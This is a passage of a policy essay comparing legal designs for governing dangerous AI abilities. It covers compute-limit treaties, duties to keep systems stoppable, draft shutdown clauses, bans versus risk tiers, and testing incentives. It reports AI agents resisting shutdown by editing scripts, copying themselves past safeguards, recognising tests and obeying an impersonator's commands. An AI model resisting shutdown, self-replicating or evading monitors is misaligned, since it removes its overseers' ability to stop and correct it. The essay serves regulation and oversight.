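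The Canadian and European tests for whether a law is too vague overlap, and the Canadian judges considered European decisions when they set out their test in 1992. But Canadian courts mainly consider whether the law gives them enough guidance to apply it, while European courts consider what the person charged could have foreseen. The European test is somewhat harder for a capability ban to meet, since even a model's developer often cannot predict what the model will be able to do.

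### A treaty that limits training compute

A numerical limit on training compute avoids nearly all of these problems. A developer knows the figure, needs no theory of deception to apply it, and can foresee exactly when a training run would become illegal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty based largely on such limits. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. A coalition of countries led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty.

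| Training compute or hardware | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 operations a second, the 16 together need about a week at full speed to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone secretly training a model on an unmonitored cluster would therefore need a long time to break the main prohibition.

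Better algorithms weaken the limits without anyone breaking them. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an ability that took 10^24 operations in November 2025 will take 10^22 after *t* years, where

10^24 ÷ 6^*t* = 10^22

This gives *t* = ln 100 ÷ ln 6, or about 2.6 years. By the middle of 2028, 16 unmonitored chips could produce in about a week what the treaty originally banned. With threefold annual progress, this would happen in early 2030.

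Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms would keep making models more capable, so their treaty also restricts research. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Governments would enforce the research rules through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to 50 per cent a year, the thresholds would take about 11 years to weaken by the same amount.

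The research rules raise a problem of definition that the numerical thresholds avoid. A statute can set a threshold of 10^24 operations in one line, but it is much harder to define research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence" without covering a good deal of ordinary computer science. The draft aims to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible and has exceptions for safe, narrow work such as self-driving cars. But a mathematician who found a faster way to multiply large matrices would still need to know whether the restrictions covered the discovery.

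The treaty is also aimed at future models. It would preserve access to current AI applications, though some existing models can already copy themselves to another machine. A country that wanted to regulate those models would need a separate rule.

### A legal duty to keep systems stoppable

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, would regulate the means of stopping a system rather than the system's ability to resist. Perez argues that "kill switch" is a misleading term because stopping is partly a legal practice, so a rule has to specify what people can technically interrupt, who may order a stop, what evidence justifies one and whose knowledge counts. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, policies and other instruments. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

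Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after filtering, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene in deepfakes, fraud and other informational or economic harms, and mostly lacked the technical means to intervene in cases involving physical harm or agents. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the general failure rate, because a database of harms leaves out most systems that somebody stopped in time. The finding about agents still supports a technical duty.

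Perez proposes a duty to preserve the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone can halt it. For the shop's website agent, the developer could cut off access to the model, the shop could cancel the agent's passwords and the cloud company could turn off the server. If the agent rewrote the script that ends its process, the other two stops would still work. Perez also proposes emergency powers over infrastructure, such as cloud services, and a right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence they need.

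Perez would require controls that the agent cannot alter. This is easier to put in a statute than an ability to resist shutdown, because an inspector can test a stop control by using it, without having to determine the agent's intent. Instructions alone would be a weak control. In the Palisade shutdown experiments, most models resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority.

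A duty to stop also has to account for commands from the wrong person. In a case Perez recounts, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. A clause requiring agents to obey every stop command would have required the agent to comply. Requiring an immediate stop can also be a problem, because an abrupt stop at a chemical plant may cause the leak it was meant to prevent.

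These stops, like the EU's stop button and the proposed American off switch, cannot reach a copy of the system on a server that nobody knows about. Perez expects some stops to fail and recommends backup channels and ways to contain and repair the damage.

### One clause in three drafts

A clause on shutdown resistance shows how much each choice costs. The simplest version bans the ability:

> No person shall possess or supply an AI system that is able to avoid an attempt to stop it.

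A draft that bans the ability itself applies before anything has gone wrong, but it is far too broad. It covers a hospital monitor, an AI failover system and probably every coding agent that can edit a script. It also sets no limit on how hard a tester may try to bring out the ability, and it makes safety research on such systems illegal.

The next version replaces ability with conduct and specifies whose order counts:

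> No person shall supply or use an AI system that acts to prevent or delay its shutdown after an authorised operator has ordered it to stop.

Under this conduct draft, a coding agent that has never interfered with a shutdown is legal, and so is the agent that ignores a stranger. But the ban applies only after an incident or a test reveals the behaviour. "Acts to" also raises the question of purpose again, and the hospital monitor still delays its own shutdown. A laboratory that discovers the behaviour during a test has "used" the system and may already be in breach. The draft also sets no minimum rate, so one delay in a million runs counts as much as one in every run.

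The last version regulates the stop control, along the lines Perez suggests:

> No person shall supply an AI system, or use one outside a sealed test network, unless a stop command from a verified operator
>
> (a) ends all of the system's activity within 60 seconds, or puts it into a safe state that the regulator has approved; and
>
> (b) did so in each of 3,000 test runs, with the tools and permissions that the system will have when in use.
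>
> A person who took all reasonable care to comply does not commit an offence.

| System | Ability draft | Conduct draft | Control draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor that asks a nurse to confirm | Banned | Probably banned | Legal if the regulator approves the battery mode |
| Coding agent that could edit its shutdown script but never has | Banned | Legal | Legal if it passes the test |
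| Agent that edits the script in a sealed laboratory test | Banned | Probably banned | Legal to study |
| Agent on sale that edits the script, but that a separate machine always stops in time | Probably banned | Banned | Legal |

The control draft does not refer to intent, leaves room for research and includes the defence that the Canadian Charter requires. Its numbers help with legal certainty, but they are arbitrary. A single network fault could also cause a system to fail the whole test, so the regulator would need a rule on repeating runs. That rule would give developers a reason to blame every failure on the network. By the usual statistical bound, a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 1,000 attempts.

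The draft also no longer keeps dangerous abilities out of circulation, which was the original aim. The agent in the table's last row tries to resist shutdown every time, but it is legal because its developer has built a good stop control. That may be acceptable while the control works. But a customer who later gives the agent an administrator's password has created a system nobody has tested. The law could require a new test after every such change, which a small business could not afford, or it could forbid customers to widen an agent's permissions, which would prevent much of the work they buy agents to do.

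## Outright bans and risk tiers compared

Under a rule on stop controls, an agent that resists every shutdown can stay on sale as long as the control works. An outright ban would forbid such an agent, while a risk-tier system would let its developer keep it under stricter duties. The fullest example of a ban is the 2023 Canadian brief, and the fullest example of risk tiers is the EU's rules for models with systemic risk.

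| Point of comparison | Ban (Canadian brief) | Risk tier (EU rules and Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof needed to go ahead | The developer convinces a commission, beyond a reasonable doubt | The developer justifies its own finding that the risk is acceptable |
| Proof needed to intervene | A prosecutor proves that the system belongs in the banned tier | A Commission evaluation raises a serious concern |
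| When it applies | From possession, perhaps from training | Throughout development for signatories, otherwise mainly from sale |
| Who can update it | Parliament, though regulators can add criteria | The Commission, for the compute threshold and benchmarks |
| If the rule is too strict | A useful model disappears, along with research on it | The developer pays for safeguards it did not need |
| If the rule is too lax | A dangerous model escapes the ban and faces lighter duties | A dangerous model reaches customers with weak safeguards |

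### Timing and updating

A ban based on test results applies only after training, when it may be hard to enforce. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different chips. The weights of the largest downloadable models take only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a few can run the trained model.

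Barnett therefore wants governments to intervene before training, when a ban has to rely on training compute or a similar proxy. The brief's compute limit could prevent a dangerous model from being trained, while its list of abilities could only be used to remove a model that already exists. EU-style tiers also rely on compute at first, but a developer whose model is wrongly placed in a higher tier faces extra tests and paperwork and can keep the model.

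Updating a ban quickly is harder to justify than updating a tier. In *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024) wanted Canada to prohibit "unacceptable risk" uses such as facial recognition in public places. They proposed that a parliamentary committee review the whole Act within a year and then every three years, and that the minister have 90 days to respond. Better algorithms could make a compute threshold badly out of date between reviews.

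Officials could act faster than Parliament, but Sookman (2024) objected that the Canadian bill already gave bureaucrats too much power, and the power to ban systems would make that concern more serious. One compromise would let a regulator immediately ban systems with a newly discovered ability, but the ban would expire after six months unless Parliament confirmed it.

### Why a ban can discourage testing

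A ban on an ability makes any model that has it illegal to keep, whether or not anyone has found the ability. Testing changes only the chance that someone enforces the ban, so a developer may gain by not testing.

Suppose a developer expects to earn €2 billion from a model that, unknown to anyone, can copy itself past its safeguards.

1. If the developer tests the model and finds the ability, it has to delete the model and loses €2 billion.
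2. If it does not test, there is a 25 per cent chance that the ability comes to light anyway, through an incident or an outside researcher.
3. In that case the developer loses the €2 billion and pays a fine of, say, €1 billion.
4. Its expected loss without testing is 25 per cent of €3 billion, or €750 million. Not looking saves it €1.25 billion.

If the model lacks the ability, the test costs very little by comparison, so that possibility hardly affects the decision.

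More generally, let *X* be what the developer loses if it finds the ability, *q* the chance that the ability is discovered without a test, and *F* the fine. Testing is cheaper when *X* < *q*(*X* + *F*), so the fine must exceed *X*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The next table applies this to three kinds of law. Under the tier, the developer only has to add €100 million of safeguards. Under the ban that lifts, it pays for the same safeguards and has an 80 per cent chance of getting the model back, so its expected loss is €500 million.

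| Law | Loss from finding the ability | Fine needed if *q* is 25% | Fine needed if *q* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | €2 billion | €6 billion | €500 million |
| Ban that lifts once safeguards work | €500 million | €1.5 billion | €125 million |
| Risk tier | €100 million | €300 million | €25 million |

The EU's maximum fine for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. That would be enough to make testing worthwhile under the tier, but the fine would have to be ten times as large under the permanent ban at the lower detection rate.

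The example leaves out some reasons to test. A developer of coding agents will learn whether its model can rent a server and install software, because customers pay for those skills. The incentive to avoid testing is stronger for abilities that nobody wants to buy, such as hiding from monitors or resisting shutdown. Executives may also fear prison more than a fine. People who never tested a model could still be convicted of an offence that requires knowledge, because Canadian criminal law treats those who suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it. An internal email advising against a test would be good evidence of this "wilful blindness".

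### Outside testing and protection for disclosure

The most direct remedy is to take the decision to test away from the developer. A law could require independent evaluators to test every model above a compute threshold. The developer would pay for the tests, and the regulator would choose the evaluators. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results from before and after they add safeguards. A ban on abilities would depend mainly on the results from before, and a developer that published only the results from after could make a very capable model look harmless.

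Evaluators would also need legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged their work. It recommends a safe harbour, a rule that shields good-faith researchers from legal action. Under a ban on possession, the safe harbour would also have to protect them from criminal prosecution.

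Outside testing cannot remove the problem completely. Evaluators can miss an ability because they elicit it poorly or because the model recognises the test, and the developer still has a strong incentive to give them as little help as the law allows. Barnett recommends whistleblower protection, interviews with staff and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. In the example, these measures would raise *q*. Raising it from 25 to 80 per cent reduces the fine needed under a permanent ban from €6 billion to €500 million, and is probably easier than increasing fines twelvefold.

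A law could promise not to prosecute a developer that reports a banned ability within, say, 72 hours and locks the model away. This promise would remove only the fine, and a developer that tested would still lose its €2 billion model. To change the decision about whether to test, the law would also have to offer a way to get the model back or some compensation for the loss.

Protection should also not cover damage to other people. *Liability for misuse of models* describes a liability safe harbour for developers proposed by Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy. The safe harbour would not cover loss of control. Ball thinks that if a model copied itself out of a test and began defrauding people, its developer should probably have to compensate them. A disclosure rule could likewise protect a company that reports what its model can do, unless the model has already harmed someone by doing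 it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces legal exposure for responsible developers, citing experience in nuclear energy, aviation and other industries. That is plausible under negligence law, where records can show that a company took care, but the same records could prove the offence under a strict ban on possession.

### The arguments for each design

The main argument for a ban is that some dangers have no known remedy. Tessari L'Allié reserved his top tier for such cases. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture, told the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025 that developers do not understand how their systems work and cannot build superintelligence safely. He compared this to building nuclear plants without knowing how to control the reaction.

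Supporters of bans also stress that an escape may be irreversible. If banning a safe model would cost society €5 billion in lost benefits, allowing a dangerous one would cost €500 billion, and *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, then a ban costs less when 500*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 1 per cent. If safeguards would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, a ban would save only the remaining €50 billion, and the break-even chance would rise to about 9 per cent, even if the safeguards cost nothing. These figures are invented and cannot settle the dispute, but they show that much depends on how well safeguards work. A supporter of bans who doubts the safeguards can favour a ban even when disaster is very unlikely.

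A ban also clearly signals official recognition of the risk, which Leahy thinks would begin to stigmatise dangerous development. His precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals and eventually won universal ratification despite the Cold War. The comparison gives reason for optimism about diplomacy but less about defining what is banned, because any competent laboratory can identify a banned chemical, while two good evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model can copy itself.

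Supporters of tiers base their case on scientific uncertainty. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the US government test models first and recommend permanent rules later. A central premise of capability bans is that general-purpose models can be dangerous whatever their intended use. This premise does not settle whether bans or tiers are better, since *Catastrophic Liability* accepts it but concludes that developers should have wider duties of care.

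The other strong argument for tiers is that they allow research. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* compares frontier AI with dangerous pathogens, which scientists may study only in designated laboratories whose security rises with the risk. Under that model, researchers could study a self-copying agent inside a sealed network, but a company could not connect one to the internet. A general ban on possession would prohibit both, and so would stop the research most likely to produce a remedy.

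Proportionality favours tiers too, since a developer's duties can grow with its model's abilities. But a tier accepts some harm in return for the benefits, which is reasonable when the harm is limited and a court can order compensation, and much harder to defend when the harm comes from a copy of a model that nobody can recall.

### Bans that lift and tiers that stop

The two designs can be combined. Gabriel Alfour, Leahy's colleague at Conjecture, told the ethics committee that countries should ban superintelligence outright and regulate its precursors, such as hacking ability and AI that does AI research. He admitted the choice of precursors was a "moving target". He also said it was already too late to keep AI systems from being good at hacking, so a law banning every precursor would make many existing products illegal.

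In June 2026, an improvised American order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier, a separate program that screens requests, to block that method, and finished restoring access on 1 July. The models were presumably as capable as before, so the ban was lifted because of the new safeguard.

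The episode is a poor legal model, though. The government never published the order or stated its legal basis, and Anthropic disputed that the bypass justified the order. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Just Security similarly argues that the law should limit the state's power over AI, and criticises the US government for relying on executive discretion.

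A statute could keep the useful part of the June order and make it more predictable. If a model passed a set replication test, its developer would have to stop using it outside a sealed network and report the result within 72 hours. The developer could keep an encrypted copy and continue safety research. The ban would lift if outside evaluators failed to get a copy past the developer's safeguards in 3,000 attempts, and the regulator would have 60 days to decide. A developer could meet this standard, which is far weaker than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

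A regulator could lift such a ban only for models that stay on their developer's servers. Publishing the weights would have to remain illegal, because users who had them could remove the safeguards that justified lifting the ban. If the regulator lifted every ban within 60 days, the bans would in effect be a risk tier with a waiting period.

### The Assisted Human Reproduction Act

Canada has tried to combine bans and licences in a law on a new technology. The Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 prohibited some activities, including human cloning and commercial surrogacy. It allowed others, called controlled activities, only under a federal licence and regulations. These included work with human embryos and mixing human and animal genes.

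Parliament relied on its power over criminal law. Quebec accepted the bans on cloning and commercial surrogacy as valid, but argued that much of the rest regulated medicine and research, which are mostly provincial matters. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010), four judges would have upheld the whole Act and four would have struck down everything Quebec challenged, so the ninth, Justice Cromwell, decided the result section by section.

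| Part of the Act | Result in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Bans on cloning and commercial surrogacy | Not challenged |
| Bans on using reproductive material without consent, or taking it from minors | Upheld |
| Repaying donors' and surrogates' expenses only under licence | Upheld |
| Licences for work with embryos and for mixing human and animal genes | Struck down |
| Rule that licensed work take place on licensed premises | Struck down |
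| Most of the system for managing health information | Struck down |

The judges who would have struck down the most provisions set out a three-part test, under which a criminal law must suppress an evil, prohibit something and attach a penalty. The evil must be real, and the fear of harm must be reasonable. They found that the controlled activities were mainly beneficial health services, for which Parliament wanted national standards. The overlap with Quebec's existing laws also counted against the Act.

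A federal ban on AI systems that copy themselves without authorisation would fit this test fairly well. It would contain a prohibition and a penalty, and Parliament could cite the Palisade experiments and the July incidents as grounds for fearing harm. Because criminal law does not depend on trade, the ban could also cover a university laboratory or a hobbyist who gives a model away. The ban might still not survive a constitutional challenge. In 2020 the court upheld a federal law against forced genetic testing under the same power by only five votes to four, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *The Genetic Non-Discrimination Act Reference* (2021).

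Licences for advanced AI would be more open to legal challenge, but in 2000 the court upheld a detailed system of licences and registration for firearms. Mitchell, in *Not a General Regulatory Power*, reads the 2010 decision as a sign that a majority had since grown uneasy about using criminal law this way. A licence for self-copying agents looks more like a gun licence than a fertility clinic's permit, as long as Parliament presents it as protection from a dangerous thing. A preamble about the benefits of AI for Canadian industry would strengthen the case against the licence.

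The 2010 decision also affects how an AI law should be structured. In the brief, a federal commission could lift the moratorium for individual systems. If a court struck down the commission's powers but upheld the prohibition, there might be no legal way to lift it. A careful drafter would put the conditions for lifting the ban in the prohibition itself.

The federal power over trade is a more natural basis for commercial AI tiers, and the AI and Data Act relied mainly on it. According to an article in Policy Options, the bill was a valid use of the trade and criminal-law powers. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute were less confident, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is currently in the committee stage*. They called the criminal-law footing "precarious" because the bill left so much to regulations, and warned that the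 power over interprovincial and international trade would limit future rules to matters with a real connection to such trade.

That limit would cause little trouble for duties on a company that sells an agent across Canada, but it would make unreleased or free models difficult to regulate. The researchers preferred either the broader general trade power or Parliament's power over matters of national concern. Under any of these powers, a tier for hiring or medical software would overlap heavily with provincial law, while a tier for self-replication would overlap much less. Defining the self-replication tier by ability may therefore strengthen the federal case.

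### Models trained abroad or released openly

Even a valid Canadian ban could not stop training in California or Beijing. If a foreign developer published the weights, Canadians could download them in private, and enforcement would depend on tips and searches. Barnett thinks authorities might still contain weights shared with a small group, but that it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using a published model small enough to run on unmonitored computers.

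If foreign developers would still cause nine-tenths of the expected harm in the earlier calculation, a domestic ban prevents only €50 billion of the €500 billion. The chance that the model is dangerous must then exceed 9 per cent, rather than 1 per cent, for the ban to be worthwhile. If safeguards would also have prevented nine-tenths of that €50 billion, the ban prevents only €5 billion and is worthwhile only if the model is more likely than not to be dangerous.

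Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative MP, asked the ethics committee's witnesses whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others did not. Alfour replied that stopping would not hurt Canada, because any country that built a superintelligence would endanger its own security. That answer is reasonable for a machine nobody can control, but less convincing for a coding agent that can copy itself, which might earn its owner a lot of money for years without escaping. For precursors with such benefits, Alfour wanted international agreements so that no country would have to give up the benefits alone.

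An American ban would reach much further, since most AI chips are in US data centres. But Barnett expects a country acting alone to worry about falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint requires inspections that each side trusts. In the meantime, he recommends measures short of a halt, such as tracking chips, controlling exports of chip-making equipment and requiring developers to report dangerous abilities. A country could adopt these before deciding between bans and tiers.

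On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement among countries that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would reduce the incentive to avoid testing under either a ban or risk tiers, but the principle of human control does not specify which abilities, if any, should be illegal.

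Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Agreeing first could spare Britain the disadvantages of acting alone, but the talks could continue until it is too late to act. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and a country without its own law would then have to improvise, as the United States did in June.
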